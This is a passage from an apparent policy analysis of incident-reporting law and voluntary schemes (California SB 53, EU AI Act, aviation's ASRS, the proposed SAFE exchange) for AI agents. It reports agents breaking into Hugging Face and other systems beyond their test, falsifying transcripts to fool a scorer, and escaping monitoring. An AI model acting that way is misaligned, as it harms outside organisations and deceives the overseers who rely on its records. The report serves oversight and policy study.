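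In the reporting sum, such a fine makes *E*, the loss from exposure, large enough to justify reporting an ordinary crash, which does the company little harm to report. The fine is far too small to matter if a company thinks an honest report could stop it selling its main product. Losing a licence is a much stronger threat, but regulators can make it less frightening to an honest company by setting separate penalties for the accident and for concealing it. Cruise's staff would have had more reason to disclose the dragging if the company had expected a short suspension for it and a much longer one for hiding it.

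The Benavides jury awarded more than NHTSA's maximum fine, but it was punishing Tesla for the crash, not the missing data. A person familiar with the case told Thadani and Siddiqui that the data dispute probably had a significant effect on the verdict. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant in its request for a new trial. The only direct penalty for the missing snapshot was repaying what the plaintiffs spent to recover the data, which would do little to deter a company that wanted to hide something.

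Outside checks did more to expose the facts because they raised *q*, the chance of discovery. Cruise could not safely stay silent once several agencies had an interest in the full video. In Florida, the police kept the car's computers for years, and the lawsuit gave the plaintiffs a reason to pay for a forensic examination. Even so, the snapshot could easily have been missed, because the plaintiffs had been preparing for trial without it and recovered the computers in a last attempt to find it. Most crashes don't lead to a lawsuit worth that much effort.

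### Where software agents differ

Some of this experience applies directly to AI agents. Requiring a company to report what it knows does little if nobody reads the logs. Tesla blamed its data systems for late reports, and Anthropic found its agents' break-ins only when it searched old transcripts. A second record held by someone else also helps in both fields. In the retailer's case, the cloud company's record of the refused deletion serves the same purpose as the computer in the police store.

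But people usually notice a crash because someone is hurt or a car is damaged, and police or an insurer may open a file before the manufacturer says anything. When an agent copies confidential data, the victim may not know that anything happened, as with the Australian Medicare portal. There may also be no equivalent of a wrecked car to keep as evidence, because companies often run agents in temporary environments that they delete after the task.

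NHTSA could question Tesla about a fatal crash because a newspaper had reported it. If the retailer's agent vendor left the refused deletion out of its reports, a regulator would probably have no news story or police file to check them against. To find the omission, it would need the cloud company's records and a reason to ask for them.

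## California's SB 53 and other laws that require incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, was the first US law to make developers of the most advanced AI models report dangerous failures to the government. It took effect on January 1, 2026, months before most of that year's agent escapes. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has rules on both logs and reports. But California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, which the state learned about from voluntary public statements.

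### What SB 53 requires

The act applies to "frontier developers," companies that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a general-purpose model. They must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about any "critical safety incident." The act lists four kinds of incident, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| What happens | Harm that makes it reportable |
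|---|---|
| Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), changes them or takes them | Death or injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" comes about | Harm from an event of a kind that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased |

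If a thief copied a company's most powerful model, the company would therefore have no clear duty under SB 53 to report the theft unless someone was hurt. The act also has little to do with what most buyers of agents worry about. If the retailer's agent had succeeded in deleting the live customer table, nobody would have had to report the deletion to California, because the loss would have been too small and the vendor had not trained the model.

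Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act doesn't define discovery or require companies to look for incidents, so a company that leaves its transcripts unread for three months, as Anthropic did, could argue that the 15 days had not begun. US carmakers have less room for delay, because even an unverified claim about a crash starts their deadline.

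The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer doesn't have to attach a log, and the act doesn't require it to keep one. The closest the act comes to a retention rule is requiring developers to keep any information they redact from their published safety documents for five years. Cal OES must review the reports it receives, but the act gives it no power to demand the records behind them.

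Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. These summaries could be useful, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. But the company chooses which assessments to carry out, and Cal OES sees only summaries of them.

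Members of the public can't request the incident reports under California's public records law. Companies submit them through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal, and the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. Confidentiality lowers *R*, what a company loses by reporting, but under the act, reporting doesn't give a company immunity from lawsuits or penalties.

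The penalty for being caught is low too. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Even the smallest company in this group takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The penalty section doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they also have to report. If a failure to report became public, the bad publicity would probably hurt the company much more than the fine.

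Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The public later learned about the German wiki and Google's break-ins in roughly these ways.

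### Who can blow the whistle

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a serious danger from catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

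These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer outside this group who saw a worrying transcript would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

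The law also protects employees who report to only a few kinds of people, which include the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate, but not journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. So even if the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October are right about what happened, these provisions would not obviously have protected their conversations with METR.

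The narrow definition of an incident further weakens whistleblower protection. A company breaks no reporting rule by hiding an event that the law doesn't require it to report, so an employee who reveals the event is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that it shows a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in

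In July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* whether SB 53 applied to the break-in. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require types of actual harm that the break-in had not caused. Only the deception clause could still apply, and an event must meet all of its several conditions.

One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the agents had done this. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, but they might simply have been using every available means to solve the task. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

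The evidence became stronger in late August, when the METR and Redwood investigators reported that some agents had falsified their transcripts to fool the test's automatic scorer. The clause refers to techniques used "to subvert" controls, which seems to cover even an attempt that was bound to fail. This matters because a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that there was no control to subvert, since the scorer did not check transcripts.

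The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was arguably met, because ExploitGym tests hacking in a controlled environment and OpenAI had not designed it to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exception, which applies only to tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour.

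The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena considered the break-in far below that scale of harm, though it resembled two of the dangers in the act's definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. They also pointed out that most improvements in AI capabilities increase the possible consequences of an agent's actions, so greater hacking ability alone can't be enough to meet the condition.

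On the other hand, hundreds of agents cooperated to attack a company that had nothing to do with their test, and OpenAI's staff missed or misread the warning signs for weeks. That is some evidence that a worse event had become more likely. Still, "materially" is vague enough that a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against reporting, and the company is the first to decide whether to report.

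Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the law has the order backwards. A regulator needs details to work out whether a model was deceptive and whether its behaviour shows greater risk, but the company has to report those details only if both are true.

### The state's answer

On August 10, two committees of the California State Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director in charge of its Homeland Security Division, did not answer directly. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he replied that the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold." He had told the committees earlier that the state's information came from voluntary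 disclosures.

Snow did not explain how Cal OES had applied the deception clause. In their exchange, Bauer-Kahan listed the thresholds for company size, deaths and injuries, and property damage, but neither of them mentioned deception. The hearing took place about two weeks before the public learned that agents had falsified transcripts. Cal OES may have had better information in private, but outsiders could not tell from the hearing whether it had checked the event against the deception clause, the only one that might have applied.

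Twenty days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, its witness, John Lindsay, was asked about loss of control. He declined to give a legal classification until the company finished its investigation. That was reasonable for a witness who was not a lawyer, but it shows how hard a 15-day deadline is to enforce if a company can take longer than that to decide whether the deadline applies.

Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, pointed out a different gap. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and she suggested that lawmakers reconsider the amount of training computation that brings a model under the law. SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents involving models trained with less computation but doesn't require it. Training computation is also a poor guide to the harm a model can do once someone gives it an internet connection and stolen passwords.

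A month later, a Cal OES spokesperson was still defending the threshold, telling Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company. This principle is sensible because if companies had to report every blocked command and stray network scan, officials could miss the reports that mattered, and some companies might look less carefully for problems. Voluntary disclosure had also worked fairly well in this case. Bauer-Kahan herself expected OpenAI's promised post-mortem to be more useful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

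But the Hugging Face break-in differed from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, as Snow had explained at the hearing. Nobody had directed the attack. The systems came from companies that were training or testing them, and the victims did not know a test was happening. A state that wants early warning of catastrophe from AI could ask for reports of such events without asking for reports of every phishing email.

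Arnold and Llerena suggest choosing which events companies should report by how much the government would learn from them. Companies would report events that were unexpected, showed advanced ability in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology, or revealed a failure of safeguards. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if no one was hurt. To limit the burden on companies, Arnold and Llerena would let them send a brief notice first and a fuller report later, and combine and anonymise reports of less urgent events.

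They would also give the authorities power to investigate and ask for more detail. One question on their list was whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before the attack. It had, but the four items that SB 53 requires would not have revealed this.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after the governor signed it. On August 21, 2026, it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that, under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

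This would close an important gap, because a company with a duty to monitor couldn't leave its transcripts unread. Whether it would expose near misses depends on its wording. "Could" suggests that a failed attack might count, but "compromise" might exclude an intrusion that never reached any data.

The summer's cases give some idea of its reach.

| Case | Would OpenAI's definition probably cover it? |
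|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, agents got past its security and read internal data |
| Medicare portal | Yes, an agent retrieved non-public data |
| Google's model guessing a company's password | Probably, though Google might argue that stopping early avoided any compromise |
| DseWiki | No, anyone could edit the wiki and its pages were public |
| Message board on OpenAI's own Artifactory server | No, because no other organisation was involved |

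The message board is the most worrying omission, because it was the best early warning of the Hugging Face attack. A rule that covered only harm to outsiders would have let OpenAI keep the message board private in June.

Some people suspected that OpenAI had a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, that monitoring requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, which would find them harder to afford. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules a year earlier. Kimura also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. The concern is weaker if the requirements apply only to large developers, and the proposal could still be good even if it serves OpenAI's interests.

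OpenAI asked for the changes in the last days of the legislative session, and they do not seem to have passed in time. The legislature did approve a separate bill, SB 813, which would create a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, AB 1 in the new session (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). It would put outside safety auditors into major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

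SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. In July he had told KQED that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful," though he did not consider the work finished. Newsom's office responded to the criticism by pointing out that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated.

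### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's model, with some additions. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe the main additions.

| Law | Takes effect | Notable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
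| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Report them within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

A shorter deadline helps only with events that a company must report. According to Arnold and Llerena, all three laws define a critical safety incident the same way, so it would be just as unclear in New York and Illinois whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face qualifies. They also found that the reports these laws require contain little more than a date and a brief summary.

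Illinois's audits are a bigger change because an outsider would examine a company even when it had reported nothing. How much the auditors learn will depend on which records they can see and how they choose among them. Arnold and Llerena also warn that some state laws restrict what officials can do with companies' assessments of their internal models. A worrying assessment could stay with an Illinois agency that has no expertise in national security and never reach federal officials who could act on it.

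*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more hopeful about these laws. It argues that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to settle on detailed rules, so they should first make companies produce evidence and then give government the means to verify it. On this view, a limited law can be a good start. But California has so far relied much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims, and the report concludes that the state still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

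### The European Union's rules on logs and reports

The EU's AI Act covers logs in much more detail. It classes some AI systems as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

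That period would have been long enough for Anthropic to find its April incidents in July, but it might have been too short to preserve the record of the January break-in that its staff noticed in August.

Article 12 doesn't require hashes, signatures or a copy held by a third party, so it does little to guarantee the integrity of logs. It sets detailed minimum contents only for the logs of certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which inputs produced a match and who checked the result. Providers of other systems have more freedom to decide which events are relevant, and a log that leaves out failed commands might still comply.

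Unlike California, the EU gives authorities a right to see the logs themselves. Article 21 requires a provider to hand over the automatic logs under its control if an authority makes a reasoned request. The authority could then compare the logs with the provider's account, though an event missing from the logs would still be hard to spot.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of establishing that their system caused or probably caused the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hinder later study of the causes. But an incident is serious only if it leads to harm, such as injury, major property damage or a breach of people's fundamental rights, so providers don't have to report near misses.

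These duties have little practical effect yet. The logging rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the act before then. Faegre Drinker noted in August that the amendment had come into force. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 73 depends on the same classification, so providers will have few incidents to report under it before those dates. The retailer's agent would probably fall outside these rules even in 2028, because tidying a shop's database is not a high-risk use.

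Since August 2025, other rules have required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

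The code counts cyberattacks among such breaches, so the Hugging Face break-in seems to fit the five-day category much better than any of California's. But the EU's duties are tied to models on the European market, and one of the attacking models was an unreleased prototype. The German wiki incident fits that category less well. The Commission would not say when OpenAI reported it, so outsiders can't check whether the company was on time.

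The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. It can now evaluate a model itself and require a developer to provide documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance. That information probably includes agents' transcripts, although the act doesn't name them. The Commission may also share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have suitable agreements with it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that US officials could learn about American companies' incidents this way.

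| Law | Does it reach near misses? | Does it fix what a log must prove? | Can the authority demand raw logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | No | The act gives no such power |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | The same narrow clause | Reports need little more than a date and summary | Not through the incident report, though Illinois adds audits |
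| EU rules for high-risk systems | No | It requires automatic logs, but not proof that they are complete or unaltered | Yes, if the provider controls them |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Generally no | No detailed standard | Probably, through requests for information |

### Subpoenas and state investigations

US authorities have turned to older and broader powers instead. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mission Local. State law lets the Attorney General issue subpoenas, which courts can enforce, so Bonta may be able to obtain transcripts and internal messages that Cal OES cannot demand under SB 53. Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for important records, but a letter from individual members is not legally binding, and they had little success.

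In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about their safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

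The FTC can use these powers to obtain the underlying evidence, and they don't depend on a definition of "critical safety incident." But the FTC looks for unfair or deceptive business practices, such as a company promising customers a safeguard it doesn't have. A near miss that contradicts no promise and hurts no customer may not break the law. Anything the FTC collects is also likely to stay confidential for a long time, so it would be of little help to a buyer choosing an agent this year.

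An open investigation also increases the personal risk for the people who decide whether to disclose. An executive at OpenAI or Anthropic who now concealed an incident that the FTC had asked about could be charged with obstruction, as Joseph Sullivan of Uber was. That threatens the executive far more than SB 53's $1 million fine, which the company would pay.

Investigators still need a reason to send the first subpoena. The Attorney General's investigation followed an attack that the victim had detected and both companies had made public. If an agent breaks into a system and neither the victim nor a journalist notices, the developer may delete the transcript on its normal schedule before anyone asks for it.

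## Confidential reporting in aviation and its proposed copy for AI agents

Pilots and other aviation staff report their own mistakes, so regulators hear about many failures that no victim or journalist would have noticed. In the United States, staff can report to NASA, which has no power to punish them. In August 2026, a group of technology companies proposed a similar system for AI agents, but their draft offers no protection from punishment.

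### The crash that led to the system

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

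The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that people would be reluctant to trust a scheme run by the agency that could fine them. The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the programme, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating on April 15, 1976.

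### How a pilot reports a mistake

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. While flying in California, he flew through a corner of busy airspace that pilots need permission to enter. Another radio call had drowned out the part of the controller's message that would have told him to stay out. Nothing bad happened, but he reported the incident because the same confusion could be dangerous elsewhere.

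NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a pilot's report. The pilot files it online or by post, and staff stamp it with the date it arrived. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs fixing, they can alert the organisation responsible without identifying the pilot. The analysts also combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the pilot with questions.

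The top of the form, called the ID strip, contains the pilot's name and address. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as a receipt. Staff remove anything else that could identify a person or company, add the finished report to a public database and destroy the original. After that, only the pilot can show who filed the report.

The receipt matters if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, such as from a controller. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the case meets four conditions:

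1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the pilot lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
3. No earlier FAA enforcement action has found that the pilot broke the rules in the five years before the event.
4. The pilot proves that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

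The FAA has also promised not to use a qualifying report itself in disciplinary action, according to NASA (2021). So a pilot who reports gives the FAA no new evidence, and avoids the penalty if the FAA already has some. In the reporting sum, *R*, the loss from reporting, is little more than the time it takes to fill in the form. If the pilot loses 0.1 units by filing and would lose 50 from a suspension (illustrative figures again), the pilot is better off filing whenever the chance of discovery is above 0.002, compared with 0.2 for the developer that lost 10 units by reporting.

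The waiver attracts pilots only because the FAA has other ways to catch them. Justin Philip Flores, in a comment on Accascina's article, points out that controllers and military radar operators can see an aircraft whether or not the pilot files a report. Immunity can remove a reason to stay silent, but it gives people a selfish reason to report only if they fear being caught and penalized.

### What the reports can and can't show

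ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act on its alerts, but many organisations act on them. After one alert in 2023, the FAA agreed to correct a pilots' chart whose holding pattern differed from the one on controllers' charts. After another, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could overlook in bad weather.

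These examples are good evidence that ASRS finds hazards, but how much safer it has made flying is harder to determine. NASA credits ASRS with contributing to larger changes, including a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented.

The number of reports can't show how often people make mistakes, because reporting is voluntary. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic had also grounded much of the world's air traffic. Controllers used to file about 1% of ASRS reports. The FAA then launched a separate programme for them and sent copies of their reports to ASRS, and their share rose to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In February 2026 it was 3%. Controllers' carelessness surely didn't rise and fall that much; the programme had given them a new way to report.

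The same caution would apply to AI agents. If one developer reports 50 near misses and another reports two, the first may have worse agents, or it may read its logs more carefully. A buyer who chose the second developer for its low count could be rewarding it for checking its logs less carefully.

Outsiders can search the ASRS database, but they can't check a report against the original, because NASA has destroyed it. Destroying the originals is sensible in a system that looks for hazards, because an airport, for example, can inspect its own markings without knowing who complained about them. It would not suit a regulator that needed to decide whether a company had broken the law.

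### Harm that hospitals did not record

Internal reporting systems can miss most of what goes wrong. In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that US hospitals had failed to identify 86% of the events that harmed patients. Its 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, put the figure at 49%.

The inspectors had identified 299 harmful events among 770 patients who had government health insurance and left hospital in October 2018. They then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these events. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. The hospitals had definitely recorded only about 35% of events, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%. The 35% is still more than double the 14%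 recorded in 2012.

Hospital staff missed events because they did not think of them as harm or were not required to report them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Immunity would not solve the first problem, since people can't report what they haven't recognised. OpenAI had a similar problem in June, when on-call staff saw agents using a message board and advised that the test could continue.

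Legal duties did not guarantee reports either. Of the 94 events that hospitals had captured, government rules required them to report 15 to outside authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported five, though 15 events is too few for a precise rate.

The inspectors could measure these gaps because they had found the harm independently of the hospitals' systems. A regulator could test an AI developer the same way, by examining a sample of agent runs and checking whether the developer had reported what went wrong in them. About a quarter of the hospital patients had suffered harm, but incidents like Anthropic's are far rarer, so the regulator would need a much larger sample.

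### Who reports in other industries

The hospital systems relied heavily on hospitals to notice and record their own failures. Other industries collect reports from more people. Wei and Heim compared nine industries: aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight have reporting systems that go beyond independent databases. The best-known AI incident databases are independent and often lack the details engineers need to learn from a failure.

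| Industry | How it collects safety reports |
|---|---|
| Aviation | At least eight voluntary FAA programmes for people in different jobs |
| Nuclear power | Separate international systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors |
| Pharmaceuticals | One main system, with different forms for different reporters |
| Pesticides | Reports from farm workers, doctors, poison centres, laboratories and government agencies |
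| Rail | A confidential system that NASA runs with the railway regulator |

A reporting system can capture more incidents when several kinds of people report to it. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of them. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that other people had also filed. The share captured is higher than in hospitals, probably in part because a bird strike is easier to recognise than many medical errors.

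Information about AI agents is also spread among several companies. In the retailer's case, the cloud company could report the refused deletion even if the vendor did not. Flores gives a real example: a cloud firewall detected activity by ROME, an agent that the Chinese company Alibaba was training. The training team at first suspected an ordinary intrusion, and traced the activity to its own agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records. Alibaba's researchers mentioned the escape briefly in a much longer paper, and journalists did not notice it for months.

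If several companies reported the same event, someone would need to match their accounts. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws lessons for AI from other industries' reporting systems. Wei and Heim cite it for the idea of a single reporting standard shared by government, industry and non-profits, which would make matching easier.

FLARE-AI is a 2026 system for people outside AI companies to report flaws. They don't have to wait for the developer to admit a problem, but they can usually see only what a product does when they use it. An outside tester might notice that the vendor's agent asks for permission to delete live tables, but probably wouldn't see the command that the retailer's database refused.

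### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, a group of technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. A week later, the alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential reporting system for AI security failures. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example to learn from. Contributors at Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, wrote the first draft.

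Members would report when an AI system got into another organisation's systems without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. They would have to report an incident even if the agent believed its target was simulated, as Anthropic's models said they did in July.

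Near misses may be the most useful incidents to report. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that nobody publishes cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails. He also thinks the usual way of reporting software vulnerabilities suits agents badly, because there may be no patch to issue when an agent misuses access.

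| Deadline in the draft | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Tell customers if there is a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings |
| 90 days | Give an update on fixing the problem |

OpenAI documented the Australian Medicare breach about four weeks before it emailed the agency responsible. Under SAFE, the company would have had to tell the agency straight away and send the confidential report within four business days.

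The deadline for informing the public is much weaker. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 30-day publication would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints." A delay would be justified if, for example, the victim hadn't fixed a flaw yet. But a company could also cite its fear of a lawsuit as a legal constraint, and a buyer couldn't easily tell whether a delay was justified.

Members would also have to preserve nine categories of evidence after a reportable event, including prompts, tool calls, permissions, credentials and human approvals. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the agent's harness, or scaffolding, to an aircraft's flight recorder. He told Axios that security experts could recommend better controls if they had access to the harness after an accident.

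The comparison works only if the harness recorded the relevant events. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* objects that a list of required evidence also determines which events institutions can see. If the retailer's vendor never logged refused commands, it would have no record of them to preserve and might not know it had anything to report.

SAFE was still a draft in September, when Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a request for comments. By early August, the alliance had grown to more than 120 organisations, including Microsoft, Amazon and Capital One, the bank that a court had ordered to hand over its breach report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Those are three of the four companies whose agents escaped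 in 2026.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group where developers exchange safety information. The forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) distinguishes such voluntary exchange from formal incident reports. Voluntary sharing with governments may be informal and depend on what both sides agree is useful. It can help companies and officials learn, but it sets no deadline that buyers can check.

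### Where SAFE departs from the aviation model

| | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the reports | NASA, a public agency that can't punish anyone in aviation | A working group of member organisations |
| Immunity | The FAA waives penalties under four conditions | None |
| Identities | NASA removes them and destroys the original | Confidential reports, but members also publish findings |
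| Who reports | Mostly individuals | Organisations |
| What the public gets | A searchable database and a monthly newsletter | Members' preliminary findings and possibly shared tests and guidance |

Accascina is most concerned about the difference in the first row. NASA has no commercial interest in what pilots report, while SAFE's members sell AI products and security tools. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers." The draft calls for neutral governance so that no single company controls the findings. Accascina would go further by keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public by default. A company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it could not decide alone whether publication was safe.

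Removing names would protect AI companies much less than it protects pilots. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace is one of thousands who file a report that month. Only a few companies run agents that can break into a well-defended business. If SAFE published an anonymous account of hundreds of agents cooperating to attack a company that hosts AI models, people in the industry would know the agents were OpenAI's. For the largest developers, SAFE might have to publish only general lessons or combined totals, and a buyer would learn little from those about any one company.

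The FAA's waiver would not fit these companies well either. They would usually meet the first condition, since none of them intended the break-ins. But the second excludes accidents, and an equivalent rule for agents would probably exclude any break-in that did serious harm. The third would be even harder to meet because it requires five years without a violation, which is possible for a pilot but may not be for a company that runs millions of agent tasks. One finding against the company would remove its protection for the next five years.

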